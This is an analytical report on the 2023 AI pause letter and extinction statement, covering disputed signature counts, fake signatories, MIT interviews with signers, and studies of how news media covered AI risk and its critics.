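On 29 March 2023, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on the pause letter. Two days later, Reuters reported more than 1,800, while the Future of Life Institute claimed over 30,000 in a newsletter dated the same day. The gap probably arose because the institute kept accepting signatures that week but stopped displaying new ones until its staff could vet them, so reporters would have seen far fewer names than the institute had received.

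Later figures conflict too. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) said that the letter had gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Wired put the number at nearly 35,000 in August 2023. The Future of Life Institute's press release of 21 September 2023, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI*, gave it as more than 30,000, and the counter on the letter's own page stood at 31,810 in August 2026. The 50,000 may have included duplicates and unconfirmed names that the institute later removed. The institute's own count of about 31,800 is the safest to use.

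The checks began because of false names. Before the letter was public, somebody added Sam Altman and Bill Gates to the top of the list. According to Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, the institute's Anthony Aguirre said his staff had removed both names and tightened their vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's was added. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that somebody had also signed as Yann LeCun. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* quoted LeCun's reply, "Nope. I did not sign this letter." He added that he disagreed with its premise.

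Altman's signature was the most misleading of these, because it made him seem to be asking his own company to stop. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of the names on the list.

The Future of Life Institute now confirms every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review the rest. For some names, staff also contact the person directly or find a public declaration. The institute wrote at the time that it had checked the names near the top in this stricter way, so Musk's signature is more certain than an unknown engineer's 20,000 places lower. For the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, which was easier with a few hundred names.

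### The names at the top

The Future of Life Institute's FAQ gave a rough breakdown of signatories by occupation, with over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, but no figures for country, gender or employer. If the total was then about 30,000, these two groups made up roughly one signatory in nine. That is far more than their share of the general population, but thousands of signatories were neither. The term "chief executive" also includes people who run very small companies.

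The best-known signatories fit the critics' description more closely. Vice's article and the September press release together name 12 signatories of the pause letter, excluding the institute's own officers. Five are founders or heads of technology companies: Musk, Steve Wozniak of Apple, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, Evan Sharp of Pinterest and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Five are academics: Bengio, Russell, Marcus, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the political scientist Danielle Allen. The other two are the politician Andrew Yang and Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Allen and Bronson are the only women of the 12.

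The first six people listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are three university computer scientists and three chief executives. One of the six, Dawn Song of Berkeley, is a woman. The Center labels two of the executives, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, as AI scientists, which they are, but a count based on those labels would understate the number of business leaders on the list.

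Small counts like these support the membership claim only for signatories whom organisers and journalists had picked out for their fame. The counts also leave out researchers who refused to sign, though three researchers who shared the Turing Award offer one comparison. Bengio signed both documents, Hinton signed only the extinction statement, and LeCun signed neither, so their standing in the field can't explain why they disagreed.

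### What the famous signatories expected

Musk had wanted to put his view on record, but said in June 2023, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023). Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that he hadn't expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4 either, and blamed a "race to the bottom". Mostaque, whose company competed with OpenAI, tweeted soon after signing that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

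These remarks weaken one version of the interest claim, that rivals signed to catch up with OpenAI, because a rival could catch up only if the pause happened. Musk and Tegmark spoke after the call for a pause had failed, when it was easy to say they had never counted on it, but Mostaque expressed his doubts the week the letter was published. Vice also reported that people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft had signed, although nobody from OpenAI had. If their companies had followed the letter, some of their colleagues' work would have had to stop. Signing might still have brought any of these signatories publicity or influence.

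Eight prominent signatories gave their reasons in the September press release. Russell and Harari wrote about losing control to a superior intelligence, and both compared AI to aliens on their way to Earth. Wozniak wanted laws that hold people responsible for what AI systems do. Tallinn said he had wanted to make experts' growing fears known and see how the public responded. Marcus complained that no major company had committed to openness about its training data, which the Stochastic Parrots authors also demanded.

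None of the eight mentioned discrimination or the workers who label data. They were writing for the institute and may have chosen their subjects to suit it. But a critic who read only these statements would have some reason to suspect that they had overlooked these problems.

### The MIT interviews

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, computer science students at MIT, wrote their paper for a course there in the spring of 2023. They thought the public had heard from a few signatories and lumped the others together as supporters of the letter. The Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publishing the letter, and the students wanted to know whether these people agreed with what they had signed.

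The students emailed 143 signatories, made up of the first 100 with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, about one for every four emails, and spoke to 21 people. Others answered one of two online forms, which asked why they had signed, what made them nervous about AI, and how far they agreed with statements such as "I believe that an AI Moratorium will happen". The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. The students let all participants check how the paper represented them.

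The paper's notes give the occupations of 20 contributors who had signed. Twelve were professors or lecturers, some of them retired. Four did research at universities or institutes, and four worked in business or software. All 20 have names usually given to men. They were highly educated and mostly well established, but few had anything like Musk's money or Altman's power.

None of the signatories interviewed had much confidence that the pause would happen, though some wanted one. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of brain science at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit". Others disagreed with the letter they had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost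 every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

These signatories signed mainly to draw attention to the risks. Reiner thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious, which they might want when competitors were rushing ahead. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was aiming at governments, because he expected regulators, not a thousand signatures, to make a difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy even if the moratorium failed, as long as the public noticed the risks.

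According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority did not, in the words of one anonymous signatory, "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter warn about. Vardi said that doomsday was not upon us and that people had to deal with "the clear and present danger". James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the exceptions. He thought that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, nobody should build it.

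Signatories who did not expect an apocalypse also worried about control. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing a reward, shared Bengio's worry about systems that pursue badly specified goals. He and Winfield compared AI companies unfavourably with bridge builders and railway engineers, who do not test new designs on the public. That criticism applies to both a chatbot on sale in 2023 and a future superintelligence, so these signatories are hard to divide into those worried about the present and those worried about the future.

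### The critics' concerns among the signatories

Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. Many talked about misinformation, and some feared fraud, such as criminals cloning a person's voice to fake a kidnapping. Several also raised the subjects that critics said the letter had left out.

In the week the letter came out, Gebru wrote in a tweet quoted by Vice that it focused on future catastrophe while companies paid Africans "penuts to have PTSD". Winfield, who had signed the letter, made the same complaint to the students a month later. He was angry that content moderators in Kenya earned a tiny fraction of what Meta paid its average employee and got no psychological support, although they looked at disturbing material for hours a day. Other interviewees objected to the treatment of people who label data for AI systems. The students put these complaints under the heading "AI colonialism", a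 term critics use for the AI industry's reliance on cheap labour in poor countries and for the spread of AI makers' culture.

Alessandro Perilli, a former executive at the software company Red Hat, was worried about culture and did not want the whole world to use an AI in Microsoft Office shaped by an entitled young white man from a top university. Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest states. Winfield complained that huge companies were making fortunes from publicly funded science. Any of these remarks would have fit in the Stochastic Parrots authors' statement.

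However, none of the paper's ten headings for the signatories' concerns is discrimination or surveillance. Its clearest account of face recognition harming people comes from Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft executive who did not sign the letter. He regretted that his team had released such a system in 2015 without thinking that government agencies might use it against citizens. Very few signatories mentioned AI's effect on the environment, though Winfield called it absurd to pursue ever more complex AI during a climate emergency. The students chose the headings, and they may have left out comments about biased decisions. Still, discrimination and surveillance, on which the AI ethics community had worked for years, are nearly missing from both the letter and the interviews.

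The study is weak evidence about signatories in general. It is a student paper based on 37 contributions from people who chose to reply, and it covers only early signatories, with extra ones from MIT. Struckman and Kupiec describe the sample as exceptionally small and biased. They rarely say how many people held a view. Suppose the "large majority" who did not fear an apocalypse was 30 of the 37. The share of everyone emailed who did not fear one could then be anywhere from 21%, if all the people who did not reply feared one, to 95%, if none of them did.

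The students also held nearly all their interviews in late April and early May, weeks after critics had said the letter neglected exploited workers and concentrated power. A signatory who had read those criticisms might have stressed the same subjects to look better. That seems unlikely for Winfield, given his field, but interviews held before the letter appeared would have been better evidence.

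### Two readings

The blind-spot claim therefore fails for most of these signatories. They had the advantages that supposedly stop people from seeing present harms, yet they talked about those harms at length. A few were as angry about them as Gebru was. The claim may still be right about discrimination and surveillance, though the study doesn't show whether the signatories had overlooked these subjects or worried more about others.

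Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticises alarm about AI, argued in Wired that the experts had lent their names to a message they did not believe. Wired corrected its report of the study, changing a statement about "all" of the signatories to "most". The correction was necessary because Koppel plainly did believe the message.

Both readings can be right, since one concerns what the signatories noticed and the other what their names seemed to endorse. The letter relied on its signatories' authority, but if Vardi disagreed with almost every line, his signature is no reason to believe them. If Weiss-Blatt's reading is right, the critics also have a better complaint than that the signatories failed to notice Kenyan moderators, because people who cared about those moderators signed a letter that never mentioned them.

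But people often sign petitions they only partly agree with. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told the students that he had weighed up the letter and found that on average it matched his beliefs. The institute had said in its FAQ that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely. Every signatory the students heard from thought that companies were developing AI too fast, which was the letter's main complaint about them. It was therefore roughly accurate to read the list as a large number of experts wanting AI companies to slow down, but wrong to read it as a large number of experts predicting catastrophe.

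Weiss-Blatt's argument is much weaker against the extinction statement, which is a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. Nobody could have signed it mainly because they were worried about data workers or misinformation. A signatory might, however, have thought extinction very unlikely and still wanted governments to work on preventing it.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

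On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more demanding text. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities had signed at launch. The text had almost 65,000 signatures by the institute's next newsletter and 134,015 by June 2026, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

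Its famous signatories came from a wider range of public life. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) led with Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* adds eight Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the singer Kate Bush and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

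A prince, a singer and a former president do not build AI, so this answers the part of the membership claim about technologists. But a prince is privileged, so the complaint that privileged people set the agenda remains. The 134,015 signatories as a whole may be more ordinary, but the institute introduced them to the public through the famous ones.

The institute's newsletter suggests that the institute valued the mix for a different reason. In it, the institute asks who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same open letter, then cites a poll in which 70% of Republicans thought oversight of AI companies was very or extremely important. This argument is addressed to American politicians, who need to know that a position is safe with their own voters. It doesn't mention the charge of privilege, and an organisation trying to answer that charge would more likely have advertised the signatures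 of unions, data workers or civil rights groups.

Two of the institute's other letters come closer to answering the critics. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, the institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, published a letter with a title about addressing "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". In March 2026 the institute published the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in which a coalition objected to companies replacing people in more and more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". The critics had complained about both subjects from the start.

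The 2025 statement includes one thing the 2023 critics had asked for but omits most of the rest. It makes public consent a condition of lifting the ban, whereas the pause letter gave the public no role. A gig worker's opinion would therefore count in principle, although the statement does not say who would measure public support or how much would be enough. It contains nothing about bias, surveillance or working conditions, and a company could comply fully while still selling every product the critics objected to.

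The interest claim is harder to apply to some later signatories. In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down. Many such employees own shares in their employers, so a slowdown could cost them money.

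## Who was quoted and which risks were reported

Most people learned about the two warnings from the news rather than from the documents, so journalists decided whose account of the risks they heard. Many signatories cared about exploited workers, but critics who claimed otherwise could still be right that newspapers mainly quoted a few famous men.

Researchers study news coverage in two main ways. In content analysis, they collect articles by a fixed rule and have people, called coders, answer the same questions about each one, such as whom it quotes or whether it mentions a risk. Several coders read some of the same articles separately to check that the answers don't depend on the reader. A common measure of their agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. In discourse analysis, a researcher reads a few texts closely,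 studying the word choice, who produced each text and for whom, and the assumptions behind it. This can show how a sentence makes a program seem to have a mind of its own, but not how common such sentences are.

Researchers use both methods to identify frames. A frame is the angle from which a story presents an issue, which emphasizes some features and omits others. A reporter can present the same chatbot as a business success or as a threat to privacy without getting any facts wrong.

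### The people in the stories

Companies dominated British news about AI well before ChatGPT. For the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues studied eight months of coverage in 2018 in six outlets, including the Telegraph, the Guardian and the BBC. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

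The experts in these stories were also a small group. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) summarises a related study of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Only 6% of the experts were women. AI research employed few women for most of that time, so journalists' choices probably explain only part of the gap.

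These figures support the membership claim as it applies to the people journalists quote. They also show that the imbalance existed years before the 2023 warnings.

Articles with industry sources were not usually frightening. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. The coders' agreement scores were generally above 0.80. Most of the coverage was cautious and dealt with everyday uses of AI, but it was more positive when the only sources were developers or vendors discussing their own tools. This fits poorly with the theory that companies advertise by frightening people, since companies that were the only sources in a story before ChatGPT seem to have simply praised their products. They may have changed their approach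 afterwards.

The closest study of who spoke about extinction is Horváthová's *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics. She searched a database of British newspapers for articles published between ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and 30 May 2023, and found 423. After removing those that matched her keywords only by accident, she had 196 articles from 33 newspapers. She chose five for close reading: a Daily Mail feature asking whether AI could destroy humanity, the Independent's report on the extinction statement, a Guardian column rejecting the idea of an AI apocalypse, a Times article by two Oxford professors on how to contain AI, and a Herald piece on what AI meant for Scottish politicians.

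Musk, Altman and Hinton dominate these articles, and all the sources are men from rich countries. One of the few women mentioned appears in the Herald because somebody misused her picture. Horváthová also found few specialists from outside computer science, the AI industry and government. The articles tend to group academics and company heads together as "experts", which makes it harder for readers to notice who has money at stake.

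Horváthová describes her politics as left-wing, says she distrusts corporate power, and places herself "in opposition" to talk of distant apocalypses. She took up the subject because she had noticed how much the press dwelt on them. Discourse analysts are supposed to declare such positions, and readers can easily check her account of who appears in the five articles, whatever her politics. Her interpretations need more caution, because she concludes that fear of rebellious machines has fully captured the discussion even though two of the five articles argue against panic. The Guardian's columnist calls talk of extinction silly and a distraction, and the Oxford professors argue that humans are still in control.

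The sample is also too small to show how often newspapers quoted women. If a quarter of the 196 articles quoted at least one woman, a random sample of five would still have about a 24% chance of including none of them. Horváthová looked for articles that differed from one another, rather than picking at random, and stopped when further ones added nothing new. This is a sensible way to find the range of opinion but a poor way to measure how common each opinion is.

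Ryazanov and colleagues analysed a much larger sample of 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. Eight were American, five British and five Indian, and the articles covered the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Software labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as somebody making a statement or leading an organisation. Both became relatively more common after the launch, and the researchers infer from this that experts and leaders played a bigger role. But the leadership label covers prime ministers as well as chief executives, so it can't show whether companies became more prominent.

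To find out, someone would have to repeat the Reuters Institute's count of sources for 2023, and the result would depend on how they classified sources who are hard to place, such as Hinton, who had worked for both universities and Google. Counting him under industry would make the warnings look more like a corporate campaign than counting him under universities would.

### Danger in the headlines

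Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 British headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023 by theme. The largest group, with 248 headlines or 37%, warned of what Roe and Perkins called "impending danger". Another 26% explained AI or announced a new product, and 13% described something good that AI could do.

The 37% includes headlines about other risks as well as extinction. Roe and Perkins's examples of the theme include a warning that a quarter of jobs were at risk, Altman telling American senators that AI could cause significant harm, and Musk's fear of "annihilation". They did not count these three kinds of headline separately, and someone who cares mainly about present harms might have written the one about jobs.

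The study's categories give some support to the complaint that coverage of future risks crowded out present harms. Mistakes, failures and criminal uses of AI formed a separate theme with 77 headlines, and warnings about what might happen outnumbered them by more than three to one. The Times had 51 headlines in the danger theme and none about mistakes, failures or criminal uses. However, the failures included a fall in Google's share price and a chatbot failing a French philosophy exam, which are not the harms that Gebru or Buolamwini had in mind.

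Left-wing and right-wing newspapers used the danger theme about equally. In 2018, Reuters Institute researchers had found a clearer split, with right-leaning outlets focusing more on economics and national security and left-leaning outlets more on discrimination and privacy.

Ryazanov and colleagues found a similar shift towards the language of danger outside Britain. Sentences about AI were three times as likely to contain a warning after ChatGPT's launch as before it. The proportion of articles with any language of danger, which included words for risk, crime and deception, rose modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%, while the average number of articles a month grew from 132 to 842. These figures imply that articles with some language of danger increased from about 300 in the first six months to about 2,260 in the next six. Growth in coverage alone would have produced more than four-fifths of that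 increase.

Two of the researchers' coders also read 400 sentences that contained danger words, half from before the launch and half from after. AI itself was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Fraud and other specific abuses accounted for much of the rise. Vague threats roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the later sentences, depending on the coder. These could include references to extinction as well as mentions of "the risks of AI" that didn't specify any risk.

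All three studies of early 2023 stop on 30 or 31 May, just as the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have caused the alarm they measured. The pause letter may have contributed, but Roe and Perkins found that headlines about AI had already risen from 38 in January to 133 in February, before either warning. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* linked the growth in online coverage at the start of the year to BuzzFeed's plan to use ChatGPT for its content and to new chatbots from Microsoft and Google. Critics who blamed the two documents for the tone of the press probably overestimated their influence.

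### A small share of all coverage

Existential risk was a minor subject in a study covering a longer period and more countries. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected articles in English from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out and summarise every negative effect of AI, and found at least one in 16,312 articles. The table shows the share of these articles that mentioned each kind of risk. The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can mention several.

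| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Society, including jobs, the economy and political deception | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, including privacy, bias and copyright | 32.9% |
| Effects on the mind, including relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Harmful content, including child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| The environment | 1.9% |

Only about 1,180 articles fell into the existential risk category, even though it included loss of control leading to war. Discrimination appeared in 13% of articles and privacy in nearly 14%, each almost twice as often as existential risk. The critics have a much better case about the environment, which journalists mentioned about a quarter as often as existential risk. The jobs and economy category was large, but it does not show how many articles were about the people who label data or moderate content.

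To check GPT-4o for mistakes, two of the researchers first classified 1,060 of the summaries by hand, with an agreement score of 0.97, and compared its answers with their own. They kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases they had found. In some of these categories, only about 65% of the cases it reported matched theirs. If both rates applied to existential risk, the missed cases and false alarms would nearly cancel out, and the true share would be about 6.7%. A bigger weakness is that the researchers could retrieve only a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, and newspapers that charge their readers may cover AI differently.

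These results are compatible with the headline study, because Roe and Perkins counted every warning about the future, including those about jobs, and looked only at the first five months of 2023. A news site might, for example, publish 1,000 articles on AI over nearly three years, 70 of which mention extinction. If 40 of those 70 were among the 100 AI articles it published during ten weeks in the spring of 2023, extinction would appear in 40% of the coverage from those weeks and 7% of the total. A critic who followed the news that spring and a researcher who counted all the articles later would reach different conclusions about how common the topic was, and both would be right.

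An article with extinction in its headline can also be mostly about something else. Horváthová found that her five articles typically introduced existential risk by quoting somebody famous and soon moved on. The Herald piece briefly mentioned a meeting about existential threats, then turned to disinformation and Scotland's life sciences industry. Most of the 196 articles in her larger collection mentioned existential risk only in passing. The extinction warning often introduced a story about jobs or regulation, so it may have brought some readers to subjects the critics wanted them to read about. None of these researchers measured how many people saw each article or how far they read, and one front-page story could have more influence than 50 articles that few people opened.

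Coverage also varied with outlets' politics. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, another 2025 study, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, examined 12,385 articles from six countries and looked more closely at American politics. In writing about AI safety, right-wing American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing ones wrote more about unreliable systems and easily broken safeguards. The articles come from the same database and period as those in the 27-country study, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

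In the six-country study, discrimination and offensive content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones, but the complaints were different. Right-wing outlets objected that ChatGPT's answers might be slanted against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant after a false face match. Counting articles about bias therefore can't alone show whether the press neglected the critics' concerns.

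Other research suggests that journalists were more often too positive about AI than too frightened of it. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, reviewed the evidence in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). He cited a survey of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic subject. He acknowledged Weiss-Blatt's evidence that some outlets put extinction first, but thought Gebru's complaint that news organisations hyped AI was closer to the truth. Most of that research predates ChatGPT, however, and his judgement fits 2018 better than the spring of 2023.

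João Magalhães and Rik Smit, at the universities of Manchester and Groningen, disagreed with both views. They studied the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable but its results as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens fighting over them. All three also compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argued that presenting AI as inevitable had served large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance.

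The Stochastic Parrots authors had made the same objection to the pause letter. The objection applies equally to optimistic stories about productivity and frightening ones about superintelligence, because both can leave readers thinking that nobody has a choice. It applies less well to the pause letter than to the newspapers, since the signatories were at least asking AI labs to pause.

### How the critics became a story

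Within two days of the pause letter's publication, Reuters ran a story headlined *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Its reporters interviewed Dori-Hacohen as well as the critics who wrote the joint statement, and they gave Tegmark and Hendrycks room to reply. TechCrunch ran an article titled *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, and Fox Business said that tech experts had "slammed" the letter.

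Gebru and Bender had been making similar arguments about data theft and low-paid workers for years, with less coverage. Now they had rejected a letter that listed their own paper first in its first footnote, which gave editors a conflict, a famous name and a possible embarrassment to report. TechCrunch also quoted the demands for disclosure and accountability, and Fox Business reported that Dori-Hacohen agreed with parts of the letter. But the headlines were about the dispute and the agreement appeared further down, much as other articles had extinction in the headline and mentioned Scottish industry later.

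By the time of the extinction statement, critics had become a regular part of the story in at least some outlets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings had silenced them. Popular Science expressed doubts in its headline and quoted a DAIR engineer. The Atlantic gave most of an article to Bender, Whittaker and Raji. Democracy Now! put Petty on air with Bengio and Tegmark. Burrell told Columbia Journalism Review that spring that she had taken many media requests, but she thought too little attention had gone to how much money and power AI was giving to a very small group of people.

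Other outlets reported the statement without such a challenge. The Independent's 439-word article, one of Horváthová's five, quoted Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in support of the warning. Horváthová complains that nobody in the article questioned their intentions. Short news reports often have room only for the announcement, while magazine writers have days to find people who disagree. Critics may therefore have appeared mostly in longer articles, for readers who were already interested.

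Being quoted also had a drawback for critics. When a reporter calls Gebru for her reaction to a warning about extinction, the article is still about extinction, and her own subject gets a few lines as the opposing view. Horváthová draws on the media scholars Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore, who argue that controversy helps build the myth of AI, so critics contribute to it along with promoters. Introducing an interview with the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Columbia Journalism Review suggested that the experts' disagreement itself made AI an existential question and that reporters might have to get used to covering it on those terms, which would make every rebuttal a reason for another article about extinction.

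The critics could hardly have avoided this, because saying nothing would have left the letter's citation of their work unchallenged.

### Two camps

Journalists simplified the dispute into two sides, but not always the same two. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complained that the public heard only that AI would save everyone or kill everyone, because the many possibilities in between were less exciting. That division leaves no side for *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors don't believe that AI will save us and regard the prediction that it will kill us as a form of advertising.

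The other version sets people who worry about the present against people who worry about the future. It includes the critics but groups them with people who are hopeful about AI. Improve the News' *Open Letter*, a summary of an open letter that described AI as no threat to humanity, sorted the opinions into "Narrative A" and "Narrative B". Narrative A is that AI is promising, and that there should be less apocalyptic prediction and more attention to tangible harms and benefits. Narrative B is that existential risk should be taken seriously and that AI could soon outsmart humanity. Gebru would agree with A about tangible harms, but not about the technology's promise. Marcus, who signed both the pause letter and the civil society letter at Bletchley Park, would fit both narratives.

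Labels had some of the same effect. TechCrunch's headline called the four authors "ethicists", although Bender is a linguist and their paper was largely about how language models work. The word suggests that their complaint was moral and that the other side had the technical knowledge. The label "doomer" is similarly misleading about people who warn of extinction, because it makes their estimate of the probability sound like pessimism.

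Journalists were reporting a real division between the two camps. The joint statement itself contrasted hypothetical risks with actual harms, and people on both sides had accused each other of wasting everyone's time. But the debate format exaggerates such differences. On Democracy Now!, Petty and Tegmark both wanted their communities to cooperate against large companies, and an editor could have built a story around that. News about AI also extended beyond this division. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), a study of English and Spanish news, identified six narratives, only one of which set AI against humans. Others covered surveillance and the politics of data.

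### Measuring what the critics changed

Nobody appears to have measured whether journalists treated the warnings differently after the critics' statement. Some articles quote Bender or Gebru, so the critics' view did get into print, but these articles don't show how often. A before-and-after comparison would take fairly little work and could start with Horváthová's 196 articles, which cover four months before the statement and two months after it.

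The researchers would collect every article mentioning existential risk from AI in, say, 20 outlets between December 2022 and the end of 2023. They would remove the dates so that coders could not guess the expected result. The coders would record whether each article quoted anyone who disputed the priority of existential risk, how many words that person got, and whether the article presented present and future concerns as competing. They would also note whether the article quoted a critic explaining a present harm or only dismissing a future one. If the share of articles quoting a critic rose from 10% to 20%, a sample of about 200 articles from each period would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

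It would be harder to show that the joint statement caused any change in who was quoted. The statement came only two days after the pause letter, and several critics had already spoken by then. Reporters also tend to look for dissenting voices as a story gets older. To allow for this, the researchers could code articles about warnings over another technology, such as gene editing, to see how quickly critics usually appear. A sharper rise in critics quoted in the AI articles, especially in outlets that had covered the joint statement, would suggest that the statement made a difference.

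They should also count articles about data workers, wrongful arrests and surveillance that don't mention extinction. The critics wanted those subjects covered in their own right, and being quoted in every article about extinction would not have guaranteed that.

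## Whether the warnings drew attention from present harms

The warnings might have taken attention from present harms elsewhere as well as in news coverage. Few of the critics who claimed in 2023 that the warnings were a distraction explained how this would happen, and fewer looked for signs that it had.

### The argument from limited attention

The fullest explanation came in July 2023 from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine. Three of the four work at Mila, the institute that Bengio founded, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They argued that a government passes only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so a worry can spread quickly and leave little room for others. Making extinction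 a global priority, they wrote, "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources" from privacy, biased decisions and AI's effects on workers. They expected climate change and pandemics to lose attention and resources too.

They also described a kind of damage that doesn't depend on a shortage of attention, in which one policy conflicts with another. If a government restricts the open release of AI models to stop a dangerous system from spreading, outside researchers will find it harder to inspect models, and regulators may find it harder to prevent monopolies.

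Richards and colleagues objected to treating the risk of extinction from AI as one of the world's top priorities, though they did not want research on existential risk to stop and thought most of the people giving the warnings were sincere. They pointed out that a large asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on that threat because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. The comparison depends on their view that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, so it doesn't hold for someone who puts the chance at 5%.

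The weakest part of the essay is its claim that giving priority to existential risk may harm work on known problems, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention can't explain this asymmetry, because a committee that spends an hour on biased hiring software has an hour less for extinction. The essay also needs to show that work on today's problems helps to prevent a catastrophe, while work on catastrophe does little for today's problems. The first half is plausible, since teaching people to resist scammers' chatbots, for example, might also help against a more capable manipulator. But the essay undermines the second half by accepting that some research on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulation that engineers never intended, would probably bring benefits soon.

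### What loses when extinction gains

Even if attention is limited, a new worry about AI need not take it from older worries about AI. Imagine a legislative committee that holds 40 hearings a year, two of them on AI and both about bias. If the committee never gives AI more than two hearings, a hearing on extinction would replace one of the two on bias. But the committee might instead drop six hearings on broadband and hold eight on AI, three of them about bias, which is one more than before. Concern could also spread from one risk to another if a hearing on extinction led members to ask what else AI systems were doing and to call a hearing on bias that they would not otherwise have held.

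Attention to AI bias could have risen in 2023 even if the warnings drew some of it away, because ChatGPT was raising interest in all of AI. For example, if ChatGPT alone would have led a committee to hold five hearings on bias, but it held only three, the warnings might have prevented the other two.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction claim into steps. Talk of extinction is supposed to attract hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the debate, turn public discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. For each step, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2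 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

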